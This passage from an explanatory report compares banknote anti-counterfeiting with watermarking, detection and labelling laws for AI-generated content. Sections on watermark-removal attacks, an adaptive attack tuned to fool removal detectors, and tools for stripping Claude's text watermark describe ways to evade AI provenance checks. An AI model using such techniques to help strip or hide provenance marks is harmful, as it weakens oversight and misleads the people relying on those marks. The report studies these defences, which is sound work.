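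The bureau received 22,478 counterfeits passed in 2024, or about 90 per working day, according to the Bank of Canada's *Information on the prevalence of counterfeiting in Canada* (2025). It handled far more in 2008, when it classified 129,320 notes for which the police had no suspect, according to the RCMP's *National Anti-Counterfeiting Bureau*. Without a suspect, the note itself may be the best evidence.

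Under the EU's *Council Regulation (EC) No 1338/2001* (2001), each euro area country has a national analysis centre that examines the suspect notes cash handlers surrender and sends the European Central Bank (ECB) an example of every new type. The ECB classifies the type and reports its findings to the national authorities and to Europol, the EU's police agency.

The results go into a shared database, the Counterfeit Monitoring System. The *Decision of the European Central Bank of 8 November 2001* (2001) treats the data as confidential and allows its use only for fighting euro counterfeits. If forgers saw the data, they could presumably learn which mistakes the laboratories had noticed and correct them.

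The ECB reports that authorities removed 444,000 counterfeit euro notes from circulation in 2025. They couldn't investigate each one as a separate crime, but they can investigate a type of counterfeit and warn people about it. In New Brunswick, police districts had to report every counterfeit to a provincial taskforce within 24 hours, according to the RCMP's *Counterfeit Currency in Canada* (2007). The taskforce mapped the incidents and alerted the likely next targets if it saw a pattern.

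Central banks also learn how counterfeiters respond to a new design. Schroeder and Scott-Doornink (2023) report in *Counterfeit currency* that after Canada introduced polymer notes in 2011, criminals turned to altering notes or passing poor paper copies, and more recently to higher denominations. Knowing this helps the Bank of Canada decide what to teach cashiers and what to change in the next series.

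### Linking fakes to a workshop

In *Forensic intelligence analysis of counterfeit banknotes in the “global and digital” age*, the document examiner Fürbach separates three questions a laboratory may have to answer: whether a note is counterfeit, whether the same person made certain other counterfeits, and whether a particular suspect's equipment produced them. The third needs much stronger evidence than the second, because a wrong answer could put an innocent person in prison rather than waste police time.

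To answer the second question, examiners record each note's features, such as the printing method, the paper, the way its maker imitated the hologram and any printing defects. Notes with the same combination form a class. The method assumes that each counterfeiter's notes look much alike and differ from those of other counterfeiters.

Comparing fakes sometimes leads police to the counterfeiter. RCMP's *Counterfeits (Bureau for Counterfeit and Document Examinations)* describes more than 38,000 fake $100 notes with the same printing defects. Examiners then noticed similarities between these notes and a fake $20 note that police could connect to a man in southern Ontario. Police watched him, searched his home and found another 2,300 fake $100 notes of the same class in various stages of production. He pleaded guilty and got five years.

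One workshop can produce a large share of counterfeit notes. In August 2024, DW's *Italy* (2024) reported the arrest in Naples of a man Europol believed was responsible for more than 27 percent of the fake euro notes withdrawn in 2023. Such an estimate requires a shared classification of fakes.

Cheap digital printing has weakened the method. Fürbach notes that in Switzerland the description "inkjet" would link 97 percent of counterfeits. Counterfeiters also download the same scans of banknotes, so fakes made by people who have never met can share defects. When images on a seized computer resembled those from another investigation, the RCMP took this as a sign that the two groups were connected, but also that criminals had begun trading image files.

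Criteria that are too strict cause the opposite error of separating notes from a single printer, which can look different when a cartridge runs low on one colour. Fürbach thinks blocking technology also makes notes from different counterfeiters harder to tell apart, because if most scanners and printers block the copying of banknotes, counterfeiters end up using the same few models that don't.

Larger collections also produce more false links. The 22,478 counterfeits from 2024 form about 253 million pairs. If two unrelated notes matched by chance once in a million comparisons, comparing every pair would produce about 250 false links. A million items would produce about 500,000, since the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of items.

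### The yellow dots

Many colour laser printers add tiny yellow dots to every page, which link it more directly to its source. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, decoded one manufacturer's pattern in 2005. Its *Tiny Dots Show Where and When You Made Your Print* explains that the dots encode the printer's serial number and the date and time of printing. The Secret Service admitted that the dots were part of a deal with selected manufacturers to help it identify counterfeiters.

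Dutch authorities used the dots in 2004 to track counterfeiters who had a Canon printer. In 2025, collectors also found the dots on Pokémon cards that a grading company had certified as authentic prototypes from the mid-1990s. The dots showed that the cards were printed in 2024.

The best-known case involved a leak rather than a forgery. In 2017 The Intercept published a classified report from the US National Security Agency, and the scanned pages still had their dots. A security researcher used them to work out the printer's serial number and the time of printing on 9 May. Many accounts, including TU Dresden's *Yellow dots identify printers* (2018), link the dots to the identification of the source, Reality Winner. But Fortune (2017) points out that the FBI's affidavit doesn't cite them. It mentions folds in the pages, which suggested that someone had carried them out by hand. According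 to CBS News, an internal audit also found that only six people had printed the document. The government could have used the dots to identify Winner, but it probably didn't need to.

The dots raise a privacy concern because they appear on everything, including leaflets and leaked documents. EFF warned that they make it easier for governments to find dissidents, and that no law prevented the US government from misusing them. Frattini (2008) knew of no European law on the subject either, and said in *Answer given by Mr Frattini on behalf of the Commission* that tracking identifiable people this way might violate their right to privacy. TU Dresden's researchers later studied prints from 141 printers and released a tool that scrambles the dots, which helps whistleblowers and presumably counterfeiters.

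An AI company could easily do the same with a watermark. An eight-digit serial number and a time, accurate to the minute within a century, need about 53 bits, and SynthID-O's hidden message has 136. The company could then trace any picture with a readable message to an account, including a satirical picture of a president. Most users wouldn't know, because the message is invisible. A regulator who wants watermarks to identify only the tool should put that in the rules, because the technology doesn't prevent a company from adding more information.

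### Classifiers outside the laboratory

When a file has no mark, investigators often have to rely on forensic classifiers. Developers usually test these on files they have collected or generated themselves. But people compress, crop and re-record the files they share, and they use generators the developers have never seen.

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra and colleagues, 2025) tested open-source classifiers on 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that circulated in 2024. Their AUC was 50 percent lower for video, 48 percent lower for audio and 45 percent lower for images than on earlier test sets. AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine item. Guessing gives 0.5, so a nearly perfect classifier that loses half its AUC does about as well as guessing.

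Commercial classifiers did better. The best were right about 78 percent of the time on video, 89 percent on audio and 82 percent on images. Retraining the open-source ones on part of the collection also helped, but none of the classifiers matched human forensic analysts.

Generators and classifiers have both changed since 2024, so these figures are now mainly of historical interest. The gap between detectors' performance in the laboratory and in circulation has been more persistent. In 2025 Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, and its South Korean partners reported that none of 16 leading detectors could reliably identify deepfakes in circulation. The same year, Microsoft reported that its own detector was right more than 95 percent of the time on pictures like those in its online quiz, far more often than the human players. But Microsoft had chosen the pictures, and nobody was trying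 to fool the detector. Hive's verdict on the real video of Netanyahu shows that a light edit can change a classifier's result.

Training on recent fakes clearly helps, which is a good reason to collect them. A central bank can test a new sorting machine against every known type of counterfeit, but someone buying a forensic classifier has no official collection to test it on.

### Traces of a removed watermark

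Classifiers may be better at the narrower task of recognising that someone has tried to remove a watermark. Goonatilake and Ateniese (2026) argue in *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* that an attacker who removes a watermark wants the picture to pass as ordinary. If the removal tool leaves its own traces, those traces mark the picture in place of the watermark.

The researchers started with 157,984 images, including photographs, art and AI-generated pictures. For three of the removal methods, they processed half of the images and left the rest unchanged. The other methods needed separate or smaller collections, because they were slow or worked only with pictures from a particular generator. The researchers then trained a classifier to distinguish processed images from clean ones. They also edited some images of both kinds, for example by rotating or compressing them, so that the classifier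 couldn't rely on ordinary edits to tell the two apart.

A classifier trained separately for each of six methods (UnMarker, WatermarkAttacker, CtrlRegen+, NFPA, Watermarks in the Sand and Boundary Leakage) caught at least 99 percent of the images that method had processed, at a false positive rate of about 1 percent. A single classifier for all six caught 97.6 percent.

The researchers then put 150 watermarked images through each of the first five methods and checked whether the attack removed the watermark, kept the picture close to the original and avoided detection by the classifier. Only one of the 750 results met all three conditions. They also tried to build a stealthier attack, which made many small edits and kept the results that its own two classifiers rated least suspicious. This attack removed the watermark from 26 of 30 pictures, but the final classifier flagged all 26. It missed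 the other four, which still had their watermark.

The traces may also show which tool an attacker used. A simple program used features from the combined classifier to sort images into seven groups, one for clean images and one for each of the six methods. It was 97 percent accurate, compared with 14 percent for guessing. This resembles the sorting of counterfeit banknotes into classes. However, some of the methods had processed different kinds of pictures, so the accuracy may partly reflect differences between the pictures.

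These results are excellent, but they depend on having examples of each tool's output. Goonatilake and Ateniese didn't test whether a classifier recognises a tool it has never seen. An attacker can also adapt. When the researchers adjusted the output of CtrlRegen+ to fool a particular classifier, they succeeded with 99.97 percent of the images. A new classifier trained on the adjusted images separated them perfectly from clean ones, so a defender can catch up but needs fresh samples to do so.

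Compression is a more immediate problem, since most platforms compress what people upload. For images from UnMarker, fairly strong JPEG compression reduced the detection rate to about 75 percent at a false positive rate of 1 percent, and to about 28 percent at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent. A platform that scans every upload would need a false positive rate of 0.1 percent or lower, because watermark removal is probably rare among the pictures people post.

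A trace doesn't prove bad intent, either. WatermarkAttacker rarely removed the watermark in these tests, but the classifier still caught nearly all of its output, because the processing left traces even when the attack failed. Some edits that people make for innocent reasons, such as cropping a picture and enlarging it again, can also destroy a watermark. Goonatilake and Ateniese recommend using the scores for screening, not as proof of malicious removal.

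They also show mathematically that an attacker could, in principle, remove a watermark without leaving traces. The attacker would have to replace the fine detail that carries the watermark with detail from exactly the range found in unwatermarked versions of the same picture. Nobody knows how to do this for a real image generator, but a natural first step would be to use a better generator.

### Logs and case files

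A provider's log can go further than a classifier and identify the account that made a picture. It is the nearest thing AI companies have to a printer's serial number, and they already use such records. Since 2024 OpenAI has published reports linking groups of ChatGPT accounts to influence campaigns and scams. It can make these links because it sees what the accounts asked for, when they were active and what they had in common. This would be much harder for an outsider who had only the finished posts.

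A log covers one company's products, and only for as long as the company keeps it. The EU code doesn't require companies to keep one. A match shows that an account produced the picture, but somebody else may have posted it with a false caption, or the account holder may only have used the tool to brighten a real photograph. Fingerprints let a company search for altered copies, but they also produce more false matches. There may be no log for a picture made with an open-weight model on a private computer.

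Several organisations outside the companies collect cases. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI incidents monitor gather reports of harm, largely from the news. These reports help show what kinds of fraud are spreading, but they rarely include the original file, which a laboratory would need to compare traces.

Rapid-response networks examine the files themselves. WITNESS runs the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which lets journalists and fact-checkers send suspicious material to forensic specialists. India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit takes tips from the public on WhatsApp and consults outside experts. Both can help a newsroom decide whether to publish, but they see only the cases people send them, and they can't compel a platform to hand over an original.

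These collections also depend on continued funding. TrueMedia.org, the non-profit organisation behind *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, closed in January 2025. The collection is still available, but it contains nothing from after 2024, and a central bank would have little use for a counterfeit database with the same gap.

### Suspected AI evidence in court

In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a housing dispute in Alameda County, California, the plaintiffs submitted a video that appeared to show a witness testifying. Judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed that the voice was monotone, the face was fuzzy and the expressions repeated. In September 2025 she concluded that the video was a deepfake and dismissed the case. The plaintiffs asked her to reconsider, arguing that she suspected the video was AI-generated but hadn't proved it, and she refused.

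The court caught this fake because it was a poor one. Current generators make much better videos, and a judge who looks for odd facial expressions may also find them in a real recording of a nervous witness.

Lawyers have also tried to cast doubt on real recordings. In *Huang v. Tesla*, a case about a fatal crash, Tesla declined to confirm that statements in videos of Elon Musk were genuine, noting that Musk was often the subject of deepfakes. In 2023 the judge called this argument deeply troubling, because it would let any famous person avoid responsibility for recorded remarks.

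AI enhancement is a separate problem. In *Washington v. Puloka* (2024), a murder case, a court refused to admit a phone video that the defence had sharpened with AI software. Forensic video analysts didn't generally accept the method, which added detail that the camera had not recorded. The jury could still be shown the original video.

To authenticate a recording under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party in a US federal court needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the recording is what the party says it is. The jury then decides whether it is authentic. A friend's testimony that the voice sounds familiar may be enough, but that test is much weaker now that software can clone voices.

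The committee responsible for the rules has drafted two changes. One of them, Rule 901(c), deals directly with deepfakes. Someone who challenged a recording would first have to produce evidence that AI had fabricated it. The other side would then have to show that the recording was more likely than not authentic. The first requirement should stop lawyers from calling recordings deepfakes without any basis, but it may be too demanding for a person who can't afford an expert. In 2025 the committee decided to hold this draft in reserve.

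It went ahead with the other draft, Rule 707, which the judiciary published for comment in August 2025. The rule would hold machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert witness to the same reliability standards as expert testimony. It is meant for output that everyone agrees came from a machine, so it wouldn't have helped with the Mendones video, but it would presumably apply to a screenshot of a classifier's verdict. The rule can't take effect before December 2027.

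Some states have moved faster. In 2025, Louisiana passed a law requiring lawyers to use reasonable diligence to verify evidence before they offer it, but it is unclear how a small law firm would verify a video.

Courts can assess a disputed banknote more easily than a disputed video. In Canada, a government-designated examiner can certify that a note is counterfeit, as the RCMP's *Certificate of Examination* illustrates. The examiner can compare the note with a genuine one, and the issuer can confirm what it printed. Someone examining a disputed video usually has neither a genuine original nor an issuer to consult, so each side may hire its own expert, and the two may disagree.

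### Could there be a bureau for AI fakes?

Parts of the technical work already exist. Companies have logs, researchers have classifiers, and journalists have networks of experts, but no rule requires them to send the fakes to one place. A Canadian bank must hand over a counterfeit, and it has no reason to want it back. A platform that finds a fake can delete it without telling anyone, so other platforms have to find it themselves.

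Most synthetic pictures deceive nobody, so a bureau could keep the volume down by collecting only material used for fraud, impersonation or election deception. Even a much larger caseload can be manageable. The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children received about 36 million reports of suspected child sexual exploitation in 2023, mostly from online companies, which US law requires to report such material. It also maintains lists of file fingerprints that help companies find further copies.

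A bureau could share an exact copy of a video in seconds, whereas euro laboratories need transport orders to send counterfeits to one another. But surrendering a file doesn't take it out of circulation, as surrendering a counterfeit note does. The bureau would also have to preserve the version closest to the original, since a copy that has passed through three platforms may have lost the traces an examiner needs.

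Linking cases would be harder than with banknotes. Thousands of unrelated people use the same generator, so a shared technical trace may be no more useful than knowing that two counterfeit notes found in Switzerland were both printed on an inkjet. Examiners would have to combine it with other evidence, such as the accounts that posted the fakes, payment details from a scam or upload times. Much of this is personal data that platforms can't simply hand over.

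The files are also sensitive. A fake may show a real person naked or use a child's voice, and a suspected fake may turn out to be a genuine private recording. StopNCII, a service for victims of intimate image abuse, avoids collecting the pictures. It computes a fingerprint of each picture on the victim's device and shares only that with participating companies. The companies can use the fingerprint to find copies, but nobody can examine it for traces of a generator. A bureau would need the actual files for at least some cases, and strict limits on who could see them and how long it kept them.

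The hardest question may be who should run such a bureau. Police have little to gain from calling a genuine banknote fake, but a government might have a lot to gain from dismissing a real video of police violence. Governments also post doctored pictures, as the White House did in January 2026. A bureau that rules on political material would need to be independent of the government, publish its methods and let outside experts examine the same file.

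Financial fraud would be an easier place to start. Banks and insurers lose money to cloned voices and faked photos of damage, so they have a reason to submit cases. They often have the file as the customer sent it, before any platform compressed it. They also have the customer's name and payment details, which may connect two frauds even when the pictures have nothing in common. If a bureau could trace a quarter of such fakes to a single group, as Europol did with the notes from Naples, the savings would quickly cover its cost.

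## Use the law to deter

When police trace fake banknotes to a workshop, they can usually charge its owner even if nobody has spent any of the notes, but investigators who trace a fake video to its maker may find that making it was legal.

### What counterfeiting law punishes

The main treaty on counterfeiting dates from 1929. A few years earlier, Hungarian nationalists had forged French francs with the help of their country's police chief, and France asked the League of Nations for common rules. Under the resulting Geneva Convention, countries must punish anyone who fraudulently makes or alters currency, passes fakes, or imports or obtains them in order to pass them. They must also punish attempts, accomplices, and people who fraudulently make or obtain equipment "peculiarly adapted" for counterfeiting. They must treat forging foreign money as seriously as forging their own, so a forger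 can't avoid serious penalties by making dollars in France.

EU Directive 2014/62 extends this list. Equipment now includes computer programs and data, and fraudulently possessing equipment is a crime. The directive also covers security features, so a person can go to prison for making fake banknote holograms even if they never print a note. Each country must set a maximum sentence of at least eight years for making counterfeits, and at least five for passing them or for importing or obtaining them to pass. Courts may be more lenient with someone who received a fake innocently and spent it after noticing.

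Britain's Forgery and Counterfeiting Act 1981 goes further than the treaty, which covers only fraudulent acts. Making a counterfeit in order to pass it as genuine, or keeping counterfeits or equipment for that purpose, carries up to ten years in prison. Making one "without lawful authority or excuse" carries up to two years, even if the maker never means to spend it. The act also bans reproducing any part of a British banknote, at any size, without the issuer's written consent. That is why Jason Sheldon, the designer Photoshop blocked, needed the Bank of England's permission.

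These laws let the police act before a shopkeeper loses money, and without having to prove that a particular person believed a fake was real.

### The chance of arrest and the length of the sentence

Nobody has cleanly measured how much law enforcement deters counterfeiting, because governments rarely change one thing at a time. Canada, for instance, set up special police teams in the 2000s, but it also introduced better notes and trained more cashiers.

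Severe punishment alone has a poor record of deterring forgery. In 1797 the Bank of England began issuing £1 and £2 notes that were easy to copy. Passing a forged one was a capital offence, and the state hanged roughly 300 people for banknote forgery over the next 25 years. Forgery was still common until the Bank withdrew the small notes in 1821. The death penalty also made punishment less likely, because some juries refused to convict. In 1830 bankers petitioned Parliament to end it for forgery because it was making their property less safe.

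In a 2013 review of research on other crimes, the criminologist Daniel Nagin similarly concluded that a higher risk of arrest deters crime, but that there is little evidence that lengthening already long sentences does. Most of these studies concern crimes such as burglary and robbery, so applying them to counterfeiting takes some guesswork. But counterfeiters also have to weigh a profit now against a punishment that may never come.

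A calculation shows why the risk of arrest might matter more than the length of the sentence. A 2 percent chance of ten years in prison and a 20 percent chance of one year both average 73 days. But if a criminal cares 20 percent less about each year of prison than about the year before, ten years count as only about four and a half. The longer, less likely sentence then counts as 33 days, less than half as much as the shorter, more likely one.

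A counterfeiter also takes this risk each time they pass a note. If passing a note carries a 1 percent chance of arrest, a person who passes 100 notes has a 63 percent chance of getting caught. Someone who posts one fake video takes the risk once, even if a million people watch it, and may post it under a false name from another country. A maximum sentence of eight years wouldn't deter that person much.

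### Most synthetic content is lawful

Hardly anyone except the issuer has a good reason to make a convincing banknote. Film studios need fake money, but they can ask for permission or use obviously inaccurate notes. But people make synthetic pictures for advertisements, jokes, games and school projects, and most of these deceive nobody. A law that treated every synthetic picture like a counterfeit note would therefore mostly punish harmless people.

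Lawmakers need another basis for punishment, such as deception. Britain's Fraud Act 2006 punishes a dishonest false statement made for gain with up to ten years in prison, the same maximum as for making counterfeit notes to pass as genuine. The Act applies whether the fraudster used a cloned voice or a typed letter. Lawmakers can also ban certain types of content, such as sexual images of children, whether or not the content deceives anyone.

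Many harmful fakes fall into neither group. A false video of a politician may change votes without earning its maker any money, and in the United States free speech protects many false political statements. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive election deepfakes, after the maker of a parody video of Kamala Harris sued.

American law on pictures of money suggests how a marking rule might avoid this problem. A 1981 cover of *Sports Illustrated* showed $100 bills pouring into a basketball hoop, and the resulting dispute reached the Supreme Court as *Regan v. Time*. In 1984 the court struck down a rule that allowed such pictures only for certain purposes, such as education or news, because officials would have had to judge the message. But it upheld limits on the pictures' size and colour. A duty to watermark AI output is more like the limits on size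 and colour, since it applies whatever the picture is about. (A court might still object to a visible label if it forces people to say something they don't want to say.)

Provenance laws mostly take this route. They leave the content alone and require somebody to mark it, but they differ in whom they choose.

### The EU starts with AI companies

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that supply AI systems, to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as AI-generated. Deployers, who use AI systems in their work, must disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility.

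These duties began on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave providers with systems already on the market until 2 December to start marking. The act also applies to providers outside the EU that supply systems there, according to a consolidated text from the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026).

In its guidelines on Article 50, the European Commission (2026) explains that providers must also supply a way to detect their marks, because a mark isn't enough if nobody can check it. They may rely on a mark that another company's model already adds, but they must still show that it meets the requirements. The guidelines exempt source code, single words and messages that only machines read. The act itself exempts AI that only helps with standard editing or doesn't substantially change what the user put in.

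Under the guidelines, detection should also use publicly available industry standards and be "ideally locally executable", meaning that people can run it on their own devices. That is reasonable for signed metadata, but awkward for a watermark such as SynthID, whose decoder Google keeps secret to hinder attackers. The guidelines allow companies to use their own detectors until a standard one emerges, but state that this should not last indefinitely. If regulators insist on local watermark detection before somebody finds a way to secure it, they may help attackers.

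Article 50 leaves two large gaps. First, the act doesn't impose a deployer's duties on people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so a teenager who posts a deepfake for fun doesn't have to disclose it. Second, the marking duty applies only to providers of AI systems, according to the European Commission. An open-source licence doesn't exempt a system from Article 50, but someone who publishes only a model's weights may not count as the provider of a system. Companies that supply only a model can still sign the voluntary code.

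### How Europe enforces the duty

A provider that breaks the marking rule faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the limit is €1.5 billion. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million would pay at most €60,000.

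The Commission's AI Office supervises most systems that run on their provider's own models, which would generally include Claude and Gemini. National authorities supervise most of the rest. Under the 2026 regulation, the AI Office can inspect a company's premises and demand access to its systems. If the company refuses to cooperate, the office can add penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover for each day of delay.

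Research on deterrence suggests that these rules should work fairly well on large AI companies, which are easy to find and have plenty to lose. They are also likely to be caught if they don't comply, because a regulator can generate a few hundred pictures and check them for the marks. But someone who downloads a model and removes the marking step has almost no chance of being caught.

Companies can follow the voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The number of signatories rose from about 190 at the end of July 2026 to 266 by 18 November, according to the European Commission. Of these, 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers, and some had signed both. The providers included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but Midjourney and xAI were not on the list. The National Bank of Romania, which issues banknotes, signed as a deployer.

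The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged the code adequate. According to the Commission, companies that don't sign must show that their own measures are good enough, and different national authorities will assess them case by case. But under the 2026 regulation, signing a code of this kind doesn't create a legal presumption of conformity, so a regulator can still find that a signatory's watermark is too weak.

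### California adds platforms and cameras

California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942) was originally due to take effect in January 2026. A later law, AB 853, delayed it to 2 August, the day the EU's rules began to apply.

SB 942 covers companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users. They must put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio their systems create, as far as technically feasible and reasonable. The disclosure must identify the company, the system and its version, the time of creation, and the individual item. Companies must also provide a free detection tool and let users add a visible label. Unlike the EU's rule, these duties don't cover text.

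A company that licenses its system to others must require them by contract to keep the marking feature. If it learns that a licensee has disabled the feature, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. Blu-ray's licensing body cuts off compromised players in a similar way, but revoking a licence doesn't retrieve a model that someone has already copied.

AB 853 also extends the law to other businesses. From 1 January 2027, social media, file-sharing and mass messaging platforms and search engines with more than two million monthly users must check content for provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard. They must tell users when the data shows that content came from an AI system or a camera, and let users inspect the data. Where technically feasible, they must not knowingly strip it. If the eight platforms that stripped the Content Credential in The Washington Post's test still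 do so in January, the larger ones will have to change their software or explain why they can't.

From the same date, websites that offer AI models for download must not knowingly offer a generative AI system that doesn't add the required disclosures. This rule targets the open-weight gap, but the word "knowingly" may let a website rely on a developer's claim that a model adds marks. People can also download the same model from a site outside California.

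Camera and phone makers come last. For devices first produced for sale in California from 1 January 2028, they must offer a hidden disclosure of the manufacturer, the device and the time of capture. The law requires them to turn this on by default. Owners can turn it off, but most people never change default settings.

The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. One continuing violation would cost about $1.8 million a year, far below the EU's maximum for a large company. The total could rise quickly if a court also counted each unmarked picture separately, but the law is unclear on this.

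### China includes users and removers

China's labelling measures, which took effect on 1 September 2025, require AI services to put information about the content's origin in the file's metadata and, in many cases, to add a label that people can see or hear. A service may provide a version without the visible or audible label if the user asks for it and accepts responsibility for labelling. The service must then log who received the content and keep that log for at least six months.

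Platforms must check the metadata of uploaded content. If the metadata identifies the content as AI-generated, the platform must tell viewers. If it doesn't, but the user declares that the content is synthetic, the platform labels it as possibly AI-generated. If the platform finds only other traces of AI, it labels the content as suspected to be AI-generated. These levels resemble the euro rules' separate treatment of suspected counterfeits and unclear notes, and they keep platforms from presenting a classifier's uncertain result as fact.

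People who post synthetic content must declare it. The measures also forbid anyone to maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide the required labels, or to provide tools or services that help others do so. The ban on tools and services is the closest any of the three laws comes to the ban on counterfeiting equipment. The word "maliciously" presumably allows researchers to test watermarks, but it also gives officials considerable discretion.

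China already requires people to register with online services under their real identities. This makes it much easier to find someone who removes a label, but also easier to find someone who criticizes the government online. A country that values anonymous speech can't simply copy this requirement.

| Who | EU AI Act, Article 50 | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Must mark content and make it detectable | Larger ones must mark images, video and audio | Must add metadata and, in many cases, visible labels |
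| People and organisations that post AI content | Professional users must disclose deepfakes and some text | No general duty | Must declare it |
| Platforms | No duty | From 2027, must show provenance data and not knowingly strip it | Must check metadata and label AI content |
| Sites that distribute AI tools | No separate duty | From 2027, must not knowingly offer systems that don't mark | App stores must check that AI apps can label |
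| Camera makers | No duty | From 2028, must build in marking | No duty |
| People who remove marks | No express ban | No general ban | Ban on malicious removal and on tools for it |

(The EU's Digital Services Act, a separate law, lists the marking of deepfakes among the steps that very large platforms may have to take against risks on their services.)

### Banning the tool

The EU has a much stricter rule for one type of content. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The ban also covers systems that make child sexual abuse material. It applies even if a picture has a watermark or is disclosed as fake.

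According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the ban wasn't in the Commission's November 2025 proposal. The Council, which represents EU governments, included it in its negotiating position in March 2026, and the European Parliament added a similar ban. The law firm Paul, Weiss reports that the Commission and British and Irish regulators opened formal investigations related to sexualised AI images around this time.

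The ban is the closest AI law comes to counterfeiting law, because it applies before anyone deceives a victim and covers the tools as well as what they produce. The regulation completely bans supplying apps whose purpose is to undress people in photographs. These apps are like a forger's printing plates because they have no innocent use.

But the rule also covers ordinary image generators that can easily produce such pictures and lack reasonable safeguards. Counterfeiting law never went this far, and plans to make the Counterfeit Deterrence System compulsory raised concerns about free software. The regulation partly addresses those concerns with a test of whether a system produces the banned material "without requiring significant technical modification". Developers must also correct reported misuse, but the measures required depend on how they released the system, including whether it was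 open source. It is still unclear how much someone who published a model two years ago would have to do.

The fine can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But small companies, which probably make many of the undressing apps, face whichever is lower, as with the marking rule. A company with a turnover of €2 million would risk a fine of at most €140,000, which might be less than its annual profit. Regulators can also order a system off the market, and the European Union says that prosecutors can still use criminal law against the same conduct.

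Criminal law matters here because the ban on use applies to deployers, and the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes purely personal use. A pupil who makes a nude picture of a classmate may therefore fall outside the ban, although the company that supplied the app does not. Under a separate directive from 2024, EU countries have until June 2027 to criminalise making and publishing harmful sexual deepfakes. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 goes further and makes it a crime to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, even if nobody publishes it. Britain has a very similar rule for banknotes, under which making a counterfeit is a crime even if the maker does not intend to spend it.

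### The market in removal tools

Anyone who sells equipment for forging euros risks prison. In August 2026, developers used their own names when they offered to remove Claude's new watermark, and they gave interviews about it.

Guillaume Meyer, an entrepreneur in Paris, released the best-known tool as open source within days of Anthropic's announcement. By 13 August it had more than 4,500 stars on GitHub, where developers use stars to bookmark or recommend projects (SC Media, *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic’s Claude update*, 2026). Six days later it had over 14,000 (Stanciuc, *Anthropic's AI watermark already has removal tools*, 2026). American searches for "AI watermark remover" rose 60 percent in a week.

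Stars measure interest in a tool, not whether it works. SC Media found that many of the tools only stripped metadata or hidden characters, which does nothing to Claude's text watermark. Removing the watermark means rewriting the text, and Meyer admitted at first that this part of his tool didn't work yet. By 19 August the tool did rewrite text, but with no guarantee that this would remove the watermark.

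Anthropic had not yet released a detector, so nobody outside the company could check whether a watermark removal tool worked. That made selling such tools attractive to swindlers. In September, *Watermark sur Claude* (Jonniaux, 2026) warned readers that websites promising to erase the mark were a scam.

By contrast, anyone could see whether the visible mark on videos from OpenAI's Sora 2 had been removed. 404 Media's *Sora 2 Watermark Removers Flood the Web* describes a test of three removal websites, all of which removed the mark.

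Removing a watermark from text is probably not hard either, since any chatbot that doesn't add its own watermark can rewrite the text. A specialised tool may therefore add little except convenience. It could even harm a dishonest student, who might trust a tool that doesn't work and hand in an essay that is still watermarked.

凤凰网's *Anthropic推出AI文本水印后，各类去水印工具开始涌现* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by Business Insider, summarises the legal position. Dmitri Roussinov, a computer scientist at the University of Strathclyde, said that the AI Act doesn't expressly forbid outsiders to remove watermarks. But if a removal tool uses AI to rewrite the text, its provider may have to watermark the new version, so a service that obeyed the law would replace one watermark with another.

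Konrad Kollnig, who studies law and technology at Maastricht University, found no ban on making or sharing such tools in Anthropic's terms either. The company's usage policy does forbid impersonating a human by passing off Claude's output as human work. Anthropic can close an account for breaking that rule, but it can't fine someone who has never been a customer.

Meyer's reasons also show why a ban would be hard to justify. He says he supports attributing content but objects to a watermark that treats text Claude wrote the same as text it helped edit. Few people could defend forging a banknote on similar grounds. A ban on removal tools would also have to exempt paraphrasing software, translation programs and researchers who test watermarks. The treaty's phrase "peculiarly adapted" could be used to draw the line, because it would cover a service that advertises watermark removal but not a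 general chatbot. However, people could still use the chatbot to remove watermarks.

### Who obeys a labelling law

Lilian Edwards, an honorary professor at Glasgow University, doubts that labelling duties are worth much. In CREATe's *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?* (2026), she argues that ordinary people will accept marks that companies add automatically, but "the unscrupulous will evade them". People who object on free-speech grounds will remove the marks or use services that don't add them.

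Edwards defends Anthropic's watermark against Meyer's complaint, because text passes through so many hands that separating AI writing from AI editing is impractical at scale. The AI Act exempts standard editing from the marking rule but doesn't forbid companies to mark the results. She thinks the rule would be almost useless if the law allowed marks only on text that AI had written entirely. In her view, the problem is what people assume when they see a mark.

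The evidence on removal and open-weight models largely supports her doubts. The people a mark burdens are also mostly honest. A novelist who asks Claude to check a chapter may worry about her reputation, while a propagandist avoids the mark by using an unmarked model.

The best reply is that most misuse is casual. Someone who invents a photo of a flood to get attention will often use whatever app is on their phone without thinking about watermarks. Banknotes offer some support for this, since opportunists and petty criminals made about half of the counterfeit dollars passed in the 2005 fiscal year. There are no comparable figures for AI content.

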